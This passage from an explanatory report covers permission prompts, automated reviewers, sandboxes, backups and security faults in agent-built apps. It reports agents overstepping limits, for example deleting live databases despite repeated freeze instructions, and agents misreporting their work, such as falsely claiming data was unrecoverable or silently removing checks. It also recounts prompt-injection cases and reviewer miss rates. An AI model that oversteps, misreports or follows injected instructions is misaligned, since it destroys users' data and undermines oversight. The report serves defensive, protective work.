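An earlier test came closer to the secretary's problem. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent working for one of its employees had gone beyond what the employee wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

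In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy something up as consent to delete it. This matters for non-specialists, who may not know enough about what the agent is working on to make a precise request. If the secretary asks an agent to "sort out the membership list", a reviewer has little evidence of whether she wants lapsed members removed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous, and recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

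Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since the test with 52 cases. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing.

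Another of Anthropic's results reveals little about how well automated review works, because few attacks succeeded even without it. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models with automated review, but only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models without it. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with it. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

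The reviewer in Yan's experiment missed no overreach, so the experiment cannot show how often a reviewer would miss it in everyday tasks. The reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three necessary ones, and users then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking all ten actions would have prevented the overreach but left the user without a ride to the airport. A reviewer that blocks actions therefore needs an easy way for users to say that they wanted something it blocked, such as the ride.

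This choice will soon affect many people who do not program. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published tests cover Claude Code and do not show how often the same approach misreads a request about someone's email or documents.

### What people can choose in current products

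Users often cannot pick the arrangement that suits them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over.

Permission labels did not always match what the products did. In the Claude chatbot, a setting called "Needs approval" sometimes let an AI model approve an action without telling the user, who could prevent this only by withdrawing access to the tool altogether. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, but its agent mode, which controls a web browser on a remote computer, opened Gmail without offering any permission settings. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, an old session kept its access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to withdraw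 it within the app. These products change quickly, so anyone approving one should first set it to ask, request something harmless, and check whether it asks.

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research proposals for permission systems. They checked whether each one required little effort from the user, defined its rules precisely, and enforced them the same way every time without relying on an AI model's judgement. No proposal fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. An organisation therefore cannot yet solve the problem by choosing a better-designed system.

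### Narrower permissions and clearer consequences

"Always allow" usually covers far more than the user has in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a financial report. If the user clicks "Always allow" in a conventional prompt, the agent may later send any file to anyone. Li and colleagues built a system that offers limited choices instead, such as allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient. The system allows later actions within those limits and asks the user again about any others.

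In a study, 16 participants chose these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as a conventional "Always allow". Fifteen preferred the new system and one had no preference. Limited rules are a promising way to reduce the overuse of "ask", because people seem willing to commit to a permission when it is narrow enough. Their stated preference is weaker evidence than their choices, because Yan's participants felt in control under the arrangement that protected them least.

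Even a narrow permission can fail if an earlier step has made the permitted action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file's name looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains what the user wanted to withhold.

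Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
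| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. Organising them this way did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept volunteers more alert than they would be at home.

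Better prompts also take longer to read. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when they saw every prompt, compared with 33 seconds for a prompt organised around its consequence. At 33 seconds each, 18 prompts would take about ten minutes and four would take just over two. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a product can use informative prompts only if it shows few of them.

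### Which decisions to leave to the user

A non-specialist is best placed to decide about spending, sending, deleting and sharing. The secretary knows what the club can afford, who should receive the minutes, which records the treasurer still needs and what members would mind strangers seeing. She needs no technical knowledge to decide, as long as the prompt shows her the amount, the recipients, the item or the audience.

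Yan's results offer some support. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% approved the harmless call to the airport but only 21% approved the public post, so people were weighing the consequences. They still approved about a third of the unrequested purchases and deletions. A prompt is therefore a weak safeguard for anything the user could not bear to lose, and the agent's access to such things needs to be limited as well.

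Commands, software packages and network connections are different. The secretary could read a request to install a package with full attention and still have no basis for an answer. Asking her mainly adds to the number of prompts, and it may make her seem responsible for a decision that she could not make. A vendor or employer should settle these by default:

| The agent wants to | Default | Reason |
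|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Ask, unless a narrow rule covers the payee and amount | The user knows the budget and the purpose |
| Send a message or file | Ask, unless a narrow rule covers the recipient and content | The user knows who should receive it |
| Delete something permanently | Ask | The user knows what people still need |
| Publish something or share it more widely | Ask | The user knows who should see it |
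| Read private messages or bank records | Never, unless the task requires it | People who choose "ask" often approve |
| Read or edit files in the project folder | Allow, if the harness keeps earlier versions | Prompts would be frequent and mistakes reversible |
| Run commands, install software or connect to a new site | Automated review, which blocks in doubtful cases | The user cannot judge the request |
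| Turn off a security setting or use a password it has come across | Never | A non-specialist will rarely have a good reason to allow it |

Some software practitioners set stricter limits for themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 23.4% would never let it delete files. The table is looser because an email agent cannot work without access to email. Nobody has tested this division of decisions, and an organisation that handles medical or financial records may want "never" where the table has "ask".

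For the decisions that remain with the user, the product should suggest narrow rules based on what she does, but not adopt them without asking. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. If the secretary has approved five emails to the treasurer, the product can offer a rule for emails to the treasurer, which she can decline.

### Wording a permission prompt

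Suppose the secretary asks her agent to send the minutes to the committee, and the agent picks the wrong file and the wrong mailing list. A poor prompt would look like this:

> The agent wants to use send_email_with_attachment.
>
> Allow once | Always allow | Deny

The secretary has just asked for an email with an attachment, so the request looks right and she will probably allow it. If she is tired of prompts, she may choose "Always allow" and give the agent permission to send any file to anyone. A better prompt would be:

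> You asked: "Send the minutes to the committee."
>
> The agent is about to email the file "Members 2026" to 140 people. The file contains every member's home address and phone number. You cannot take the email back once it has gone.
>
> See the file | See the 140 recipients
>
> Send this email | Don't send this email | Never email members' addresses

The better prompt begins with the secretary's own words, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, so that she can compare the action with what she asked for. The file and the number of recipients should come from the harness's record of the action, because the agent's description may repeat its mistake. The prompt then shows the consequence and whether she can reverse it. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing reversibility because people judge a deletion very differently when they know they can restore the file. The links let her check each claim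 before she decides.

The prompt does not recommend an answer. The secretary can, for example, refuse this one email or forbid the agent from ever sending members' addresses by email. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If the secretary had only a "Deny" button, she might stop this email and then find that the agent had shared the same list through a link.

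The harness can show the consequence only if it can identify what is in the file. The monitoring system that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of the violations in its test, so a product will sometimes have to show that the consequence is unknown. A line such as "This file has not been checked for personal details" gives the secretary a reason to open the file. Without that line, she may assume the file contains no personal details.

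An organisation can test its approval prompts the way Anthropic tested its reviewer. It sets up a practice mailbox, has the agent make a few dozen routine requests, and inserts one that would send the wrong file to the wrong people. Placing that request late in the session matters because a user who would catch it as the third prompt may approve it as the fiftieth.

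## Limiting what the agent can reach and making its actions reversible

Tired users and automated reviewers will sometimes approve the wrong action. The harm this causes depends on what the agent could reach and whether anyone can reverse what it did.

### What people lose

The fullest evidence so far comes from Zhong and colleagues' set of 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They analysed the harm in 207 of these, in which someone lost something or demonstrated a working attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords and keys in 17%. An overwritten file can be harder to notice than a deleted one because it is still in its folder. Some agents replaced real content with data they made up.

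In 42% of cases the harm went beyond the project folder, to system files, the user's other documents or stored secrets. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but in a typed command that character stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

The agent rarely alerted anyone to the harm. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up steps for recovering the data.

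Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% could not be fully recovered, with 23% ending in total loss and 17% in partial loss. Another 29% took a lot of work to put right, and 31% were easy to fix. The examples suggest that recovery depended largely on whether an earlier copy existed. People who lost personal files without a backup got nothing back, while programmers who had saved an earlier version could often restore it with one command.

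These percentages are not failure rates, because people post about losses that upset them and nobody knows how many sessions went well. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, and nearly all concern coding tools, so they provide little evidence about hosted app builders or email agents. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

Knowing the causes helps in choosing protections. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, either because it ignored the instruction or because the harness had dropped it from a long conversation. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most proposed defences also rely on a model's judgement. They list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open research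 problem.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and by SaaStr's count he repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 about companies.

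The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it by hand. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but that explanation is no more trustworthy than its claim about recovery.

At the time, a Replit app used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr's team had never imagined this, and a club secretary would have even less reason to suspect it. An instruction was the only protection the real records had from the agent's experiments.

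Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases, improve its tools for restoring earlier versions, and add a planning mode in which users could discuss an app without the agent changing it. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, which the agent had lacked when it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

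The separation matters most, because the same mistake would now destroy test records rather than live ones. SaaStr pointed out that a planning mode does not enforce a freeze once the agent resumes work. Better documentation makes the agent less likely to give a wrong answer about recovery, but a user in Lemkin's position should still check with the hosting company before giving up on the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent.

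### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's sandbox on each command and any program the command starts. The limits hold even if the model fails to follow an instruction or follows a hostile one.

A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic warns that an agent under an attacker's influence could send private files out if its network access isn't limited, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access isn't limited.

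The default boundary may also be wider than users expect. In October 2025, Anthropic described a default in which commands could change files only in the project folder but could read almost everything on the computer. Such a sandbox would protect the secretary's family photographs from deletion, but her bank statements could still leak if she also let the agent connect to an unsafe site.

Sandboxes can fail to protect people. Zhong and colleagues linked 41 of their reports to sandboxes that were too strict for ordinary work, allowed too much inside their boundary, or both. When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, many harnesses offer to run it again outside. After enough of these offers, some users switch the sandbox off. Even a sandbox that works as designed leaves the files inside it exposed, so the agent can still delete the membership list if it is in the project folder.

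Setting up a sandbox can also be hard for a non-specialist. Claude Code's sandbox does not run directly on Windows, and on Linux, Anthropic tells users to install two extra packages first. Anthropic also notes that the sandbox covers the agent's commands but not its other built-in tools. It would be simpler for the secretary to use a hosted agent and upload copies of the few files it needs. The company running the agent would then hold those copies, but the agent could not reach the rest of her computer.

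### Separate data and read-only connections

Replit now separates test and live databases, and its agent can change only the test database. The agent answers questions about the live database using a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

A read-only connection stops an agent from changing data but not from disclosing it. An agent that can read the members' addresses can still repeat them in an email or copy them into another file. If the agent is working on the app's design, giving it made-up member records is safer than giving it any access to the real ones.

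The separation makes small repairs slower. If a live record contains a misspelt name, the secretary has to open the live database, turn on editing and correct it herself. Some people also lose track of which database is which. While Replit was introducing the change, a user posted on its forum under the title *Development Database?*. The user had just noticed that label on a database full of real customers' data and asked where the live one was.

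The separation also has a gap when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies changes in the database's structure to the live data. Suppose the agent has renamed the "phone" column to "mobile". The user must confirm on the publishing screen that this is a rename, or Replit deletes the column's contents. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. The secretary can make this decision well if the warning is worded as losing every member's phone number, but she will struggle if it is worded as dropping a column.

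Replit's limits also apply to the database that Replit manages, but an app can instead use an outside database through a key that the user has added. The agent may then have whatever powers that key grants, so the user needs to find out which database the app uses before relying on the limits.

### Narrow keys, short-lived keys and spending caps

In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live data of a start-up called PocketOS. While working on an unrelated problem, it found a key on the user's computer and sent a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

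Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered keys limited to a single project, or to one environment within it, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a key with too much power. A key limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live data.

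An access key with narrow permissions limits the damage from a mistake nobody foresaw. But someone has to choose those permissions, and a non-specialist may pick the broadest option because it makes everything work. A vendor can help by making the narrow key the default and describing each option by the worst thing it allows, such as "can delete every project in your account".

A short-lived key expires, so a copy left in an old file soon becomes useless, though the user has to log in again from time to time. Railway now offers a connection for agents that works this way. The user logs in through a browser, picks the projects the agent may manage, and leaves no key on the computer. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

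A spending cap works even if nobody is watching. Replit offers usage limits and budgets for the costs of its own AI features, which helps when an agent keeps retrying a failed task overnight. But a cap limits useful and wasteful spending alike, so one that is too low may interrupt useful work. It also applies only to the account on which the user sets it. If the secretary lets an agent buy supplies, a budget on Replit will not limit what the agent spends in a shop, but a prepaid card with £50 on it would.

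### Backups that the agent cannot touch

PocketOS had backups, but they seemed to have disappeared along with the data. Jer Crane, the company's founder, blamed Railway. He says in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data and that one command could wipe both without confirmation. Abdelwahab writes instead that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data, but on either account PocketOS could not reach a backup when it needed one and depended on Railway's staff.

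If the agent's own login or key can delete a backup, the backup protects against a broken disk but not against the agent. Programmers often rely on Git, a system that records earlier versions of a project. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can overwrite or delete. Git also leaves out files outside the project and any that the user has told it to ignore. A club could keep a crude backup that no agent can reach, such as a weekly copy of its membership list on a memory stick in a drawer.

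Railway has also made deletions reversible on the route that the agent used. Anyone who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly to Railway's systems deleted data at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for those commands. A limit protects data reliably only if it covers every route to the data, and limits on local agents can also miss one. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the commands that an agent could run instead. An agent that was blocked from opening a file with one of those tools could still print the file's contents with a command.

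A backup also has to last until someone notices the loss. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan 7 days of history for a live database, and those on its Pro and Teams plans 28 days. Suppose an agent's faulty code silently removes twelve members, and the secretary checks the full list every 30 days. If the loss is equally likely at any time between checks, the chance that she discovers it while the history still covers it is:

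length of history ÷ time between checks

That comes to 7/30, or about 23%, on the cheaper plan, and 28/30, or about 93%, on the more expensive ones. Checking once a week would help her more than paying for the longer history, because 7 days of history would then be just enough. A member's complaint about a missing record would also shorten the delay.

According to Replit, a restore affects the whole database and can replace newer data. If the secretary restores the version from five days ago to recover the twelve members, she may lose everyone who joined since. She should save a copy of the current list first, then add the new members back from it.

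### Staging and snapshots

Staging holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. A snapshot is a saved copy of a project that the user can return to. Replit automatically takes snapshots, which it calls checkpoints, while the agent works. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that each checkpoint includes the test database, but that rolling back does not restore it unless the user ticks an extra option. The user has to restore the live database separately. A secretary who rolls back the app and sees the old design return could easily assume that the old membership list is back too.

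Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that applies staging and snapshots to every file a local agent can reach. It sits between the agent and the computer's files and works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stores any changes separately and leaves the original files alone, but the agent sees the files as if the changes had gone through.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
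3. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

Nobody can undo an agent reading a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file in a protected place and denies access if the user doesn't answer in time.

To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote eleven tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted some of it. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the eleven. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten and asked the user before going ahead in the eleventh.

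In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job. One script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent treated this as a normal step in releasing software. YoloFS still held the changes in staging, where a user could have rejected them.

The protection did not interfere with ordinary work. Over 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Permission prompts fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task because the agent could work freely inside the project and asked only about files outside it.

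These results are promising, but they come from the people who built the system, and the test conditions favored it. The projects with hidden damage contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. A program answered the prompts in place of a person, so the tests did not measure how many users would have rejected the three changes that the agent accepted. The secretary could not use YoloFS today anyway, because it runs on Linux and users control it by typing commands.

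Her success at the final review would probably depend on what she was reviewing. She would understand "Deleted: Members 2026" without explanation, but "Deleted: src" would mean nothing to her unless she knew that programmers often keep source code in a folder with that name. Staging is therefore likely to work better for her own documents than for the inner workings of an app, where she would need to try the staged version to see whether it still works.

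### Which actions anyone can undo

Undo suits people who cannot judge an action in advance, because they only need to recognise a bad result. The secretary can let the agent work, and if she sees that the crew list is empty, she can restore the earlier one.

It works much less well once the effects are in someone else's hands. Five mistakes that an agent could make for the rowing club show the difference:

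| What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a file | Yes, if an earlier copy exists | The user | Seconds with an undo feature, longer from a backup |
| Deletes a live database | Yes, if a backup survives or the host delays deletion | The user or the hosting company | Minutes to days |
| Sends an email to the wrong people | No, once it has arrived | The user can only ask recipients to delete it | No reliable end point |
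| Pays the wrong company | Sometimes | The payee or the bank | Often days or weeks, if at all |
| Leaks a secret key | No, but the owner can cancel the key | The key's owner | Minutes, once someone notices |

An overwritten file is the easiest case to reverse, but "undo" in an agent's menu may not cover everything the agent did. When the agent runs a command, the harness may not be able to identify in advance which files will change, so it may not have saved copies of them. The user should test this once by having the agent run a command that changes an unimportant file, then trying to restore it.

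If an agent deletes a database, the secretary should stop the agent, because its attempts to repair the mistake can make things worse. She should then contact the hosting company before its recovery deadline. Replit's support staff, for example, can recover an entire database within seven days of a user removing it, after which Replit deletes it permanently. This is separate from the history she can use to recover individual records.

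An email cannot be undone once it is sent. Some mail services hold a message for a few seconds before sending it, which helps only if the user is watching. It is better for the agent to write drafts and for the secretary to press "Send". This is less convenient, and she still has to check the recipients and attachments. If the agent also has permission to send, only its instructions keep it from sending the email itself.

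Payments can follow the same pattern, with the agent filling the basket and the user paying. Where that is too slow, a spending cap limits the loss. The user can't count on a refund, because it depends on the payee's or the bank's rules, and money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered.

A leaked key is often less serious than leaked personal details, because the club can cancel and replace a key but cannot replace its members' home addresses. Cancelling the key does not undo anything a stranger has already done with it, and may break the app until someone installs the new one. The owner also has to know about the leak. Zhong and colleagues report that, in 8% of the cases where it was known whether the affected person was aware, that person never found out. Those cases typically involved agents quietly sending out passwords or keys.

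For disclosure and payment, then, the protection has to be in place before the agent acts. The secretary can withhold the members' addresses when the agent does not need them, and give it access to no more money than the club can afford to lose.

### Which protections are on by default

Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six local agents as of about March 2026. The last two columns of this table describe only the agents' built-in file tools, since commands follow other rules:

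| Agent | Sandbox for commands | Changing a file in the project folder | Changing a file elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user enables it | Asks | Asks |
| Codex | On, but may offer to rerun a command outside | Allows | Refuses |
| Cursor | On, but may offer to rerun a command outside | Allows | Allows |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user enables it | Asks | Refuses |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Off until the user enables it | Asks | Refuses |
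| OpenCode | None | Allows | Asks |

Anthropic has since made automated review the default in Claude Code, so the agent now edits files in the project folder without asking. In its May 2026 documentation, Anthropic still told users to enable the sandbox themselves. Someone who keeps the default settings therefore relies mainly on the second model's review and on saved copies of edited files.

Codex and Cursor have the stronger starting point because they begin in a sandbox. Their weakness is that they offer to run a blocked command outside it, and accepting removes the protection just when it has stopped something. An employer that gives such an agent to non-specialists should turn this offer off if the product allows it, and accept that some tasks will then need a technician's help.

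Among app builders, Replit turns on the most important limits by default. It separates a new app's test data from its live data once the user publishes the app, prevents the agent from changing the live database, and saves checkpoints automatically. The user still has to find the restore function and remember that it treats code and data separately.

Lovable, by contrast, is withdrawing its split between test and live data. Its descriptions of drafts conflict, so until users have tested with a made-up member, they should assume that a request to the agent may change real records. The secretary, who builds on Lovable, should save a copy of the membership list outside the project before she asks for any change to how the app stores or deletes members.

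## Checking an app before other people use it

Once the rowing club's page is online, strangers can send it requests that the secretary would never think of making. One of those requests might return the whole membership list, even if the page works for every member. Trying out the app's features can expose a lost booking or a wrong balance, but it is unlikely to reveal this kind of fault.

### How a working page can expose every member

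When a member opens her profile, the page in her browser sends a request to the club's database. The database returns her record and the page displays it.

The agent can enforce the rule "members see only their own details" in the page or in the database. If only the page enforces it, the result looks right, but the page runs on the visitor's computer, so anyone can use their browser's built-in tools to find the request, change "this member" to "all members" and send it again. If the database enforces the rule, it rejects the altered request. Supabase, a hosted database service popular for vibe-coded apps, calls this feature row-level security.

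On the club's page, broken access control could take several forms:

- The membership table has no rule, so a stranger who has never logged in can download it.
- The rule checks that visitors have logged in but not who they are, so anyone who joins can read every member's address.
- The rule covers reading but not changing, so a member can mark her own subscription as paid.

### Faults in 200 published apps

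Deng and colleagues looked for security faults in apps that were already public. They searched GitHub for projects in which an agent had made at least 90% of the saved changes and written at least 90% of the code, and collected 9,041. They then randomly sampled 200 of the 984 web apps that had a working public address.

Two AI agents audited each app twice, using a different set of security guidance each time. This produced 11,150 reports of possible faults, many of them duplicates. After merging the duplicates, the researchers had another agent send harmless probes to the live app to check whether each attack would work. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining reports and counted a fault only if both agreed that an attacker could exploit it.

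The researchers confirmed 1,186 faults. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one, and half of those had six or more. They rated 65.77% of the faults as critical or high in severity, and 9.36% as low.

Broken access control was the most common kind of fault, with 339 faults across 64% of the apps. About 77% of these faults were in code that runs on the server, which users never see. Injection faults affected 54% of the apps. In an injection attack, a visitor types text that the app treats as a command or part of its own code. This resembles prompt injection but doesn't need an AI model. In 51.5% of the apps, checks of visitors' identity were missing or didn't work.

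The 91% includes apps whose only fault was minor, so it overstates how many would expose people's personal details to a stranger. The apps were probably more elaborate than most club pages, because the sample left out small projects. Apps with up to 5,000 lines of code had about two faults on average, and those with more than 20,000 lines had about twelve. The researchers probably didn't miss many faults, because two outside experts who audited 20 apps without seeing their results found nothing new.

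Other tools have similar problems. Tenzai, a security start-up, tested sites built with tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Replit and Devin. It told Holmes and McLaughlin, who report on the tests in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that attackers could trick such sites into leaking sensitive data or sending money to the wrong person.

### Why agents leave these faults in

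Deng and colleagues traced each fault through the app's code and history and sorted the causes into eight groups. The examples in the last column show what each could look like on the club's page:

| Cause | Share of faults | Critical or high | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 55.5% | 58% | Nobody asks for a rule that stops members reading each other's records |
| Demo-oriented design | 14.7% | 79% | The agent sets a simple administrator password so that the committee can see a demonstration |
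| Incomplete changes | 9.3% | 66% | A new login check protects new pages but not the old page for downloading the list |
| Side effects of a repair | 8.4% | 77% | The agent clears an error message by removing the check that caused it |
| Steps left to the user | 6.1% | 67% | The agent expects the secretary to keep a backup file out of a public folder |
| Forgotten tasks | 4.2% | 90% | A note says to add the password check later |
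| Invented technical details | 1.1% | Not reported | The code relies on an encryption command that does not exist |
| Unsafe instructions | 0.8% | 100% | The secretary asks the agent to put the payment key in the page |

Hidden security rules are requirements that a feature must meet to be safe but that the user's request doesn't mention. For example, the app should store passwords in scrambled form, check what visitors type, and enforce access on the server. A non-specialist doesn't ask for these things because she doesn't know about them, and the app looks the same without them. Telling her to test more carefully would prevent few of these faults, so the agent or the platform has to supply the missing rules.

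Shortcuts that are reasonable in a demo become a problem when the app's creator publishes the same version for real people. One app kept the keys to users' outside accounts in the browser, in a form that anyone could decode, and a comment in the code described this as suitable for a demo.

Incomplete changes and side effects of repairs arise as the agent works on an existing app. In one project, the agent added a check to a new part of the app but left 11 older entry points unprotected. In another, it worked around an error in the login service by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed name and password written into the code. To the user, the error appeared to be fixed. These problems may be especially common among non-specialists, since Fawzy and colleagues found that less experienced users were more likely to respond to a fault by asking the AI again.

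The remaining causes are rarer but often serious. One app let in anyone who entered a registered email address, because the agent had put off the password check and never returned to it. Another agent exported a database to backup files, and the user uploaded them, with people's names and email addresses, to a public GitHub project. A third app called an encryption command that does not exist, and kept running without encryption when the command failed. Unsafe instructions may be more common than the measured 0.8%, because the researchers could only count those that left a trace in the project.

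### Data that strangers could reach

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how much a single missing protection can expose. Its founder said he hadn't written any of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz, a company that sells cloud security, reports that its researchers examined the site on 31 January 2026 and found a Supabase key in its pages within minutes.

Supabase designed that key to be public, because row-level security is supposed to limit what anyone can do with it. Moltbook had no row-level security rules, so anyone with the key could read 1.5 million agents' access keys, tens of thousands of email addresses and private messages, some of which contained passwords for other services. They could also take over any agent's account.

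Moltbook's team needed four rounds of repairs over about three hours. After the first two, Wiz could still edit any post on the site, and after the third it found more exposed tables. Someone in the secretary's position who asks an agent to "fix the leak" should therefore test the whole app again afterward, including whether strangers can change its data.

Missing or faulty rules had already affected many smaller sites. CVE-2025-48757, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes the problem in apps built with Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that Palmer and a colleague checked the home pages of 1,645 Lovable projects and found inadequate rules in 170 (10.3%). They worked for Replit, a competitor, and Lovable disputes the entry, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025).

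In May 2026, Red Access, a security company, publicised a much larger scan of apps and other web assets made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Press accounts disagree about its results. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that about 5,000 had sensitive corporate data. Futurism's *Open Door Policy* describes 5,000 apps with almost no security and says 40% exposed sensitive data, but does not make clear what the 40% is a share of.

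Red Access wrote in The Hacker News (2026) that it had found more than 380,000 publicly accessible assets, of which roughly 5,000 looked as if they belonged to companies. More than 2,000 of those 5,000 held sensitive data, which explains the 40%. Neither the 40% nor the 2,000 assets' share of everything the scan found, about 0.5%, is an overall rate of exposure, because the count covers only the assets that looked corporate.

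Red Access sells a product for finding such apps, so it benefits from alarming numbers. However, Axios independently confirmed several of the exposures, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers.

Many of these apps had no login. The researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and that search engines had listed many of the apps. An employee might believe that only colleagues know an app's address when anyone can find it through Google. The setting that controls who can visit the app is therefore the first thing to check, and a non-specialist can check it without help.

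### Asking the agent for safer code

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a different request, model or harness would have prevented the faults. They chose 70 of the confirmed faults and returned each project to its state before the fault appeared. They then asked an agent to build the same feature again, three times under each of eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The baseline was a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, sent to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. Each of the other set-ups changed one thing:

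| Set-up | Runs in which the fault returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Asking for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Adding security instructions to the harness | 25 | 11.9% |
| Asking for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Using a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
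| Giving detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for code that was ready for production took the least effort and worked as well as any other measure. It cut the rate by more than half, and it worked particularly well against hidden security rules, where the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. Asking the agent to review changes left that rate at 24.2%. An agent that has overlooked a requirement may overlook it again during a general review, whereas "ready for production" at least signals that the code has to be fit for real use.

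Adding security instructions to the harness had almost the same effect, and a vendor could do this for everyone. But these were instructions for the model to follow, and the harness did not enforce them.

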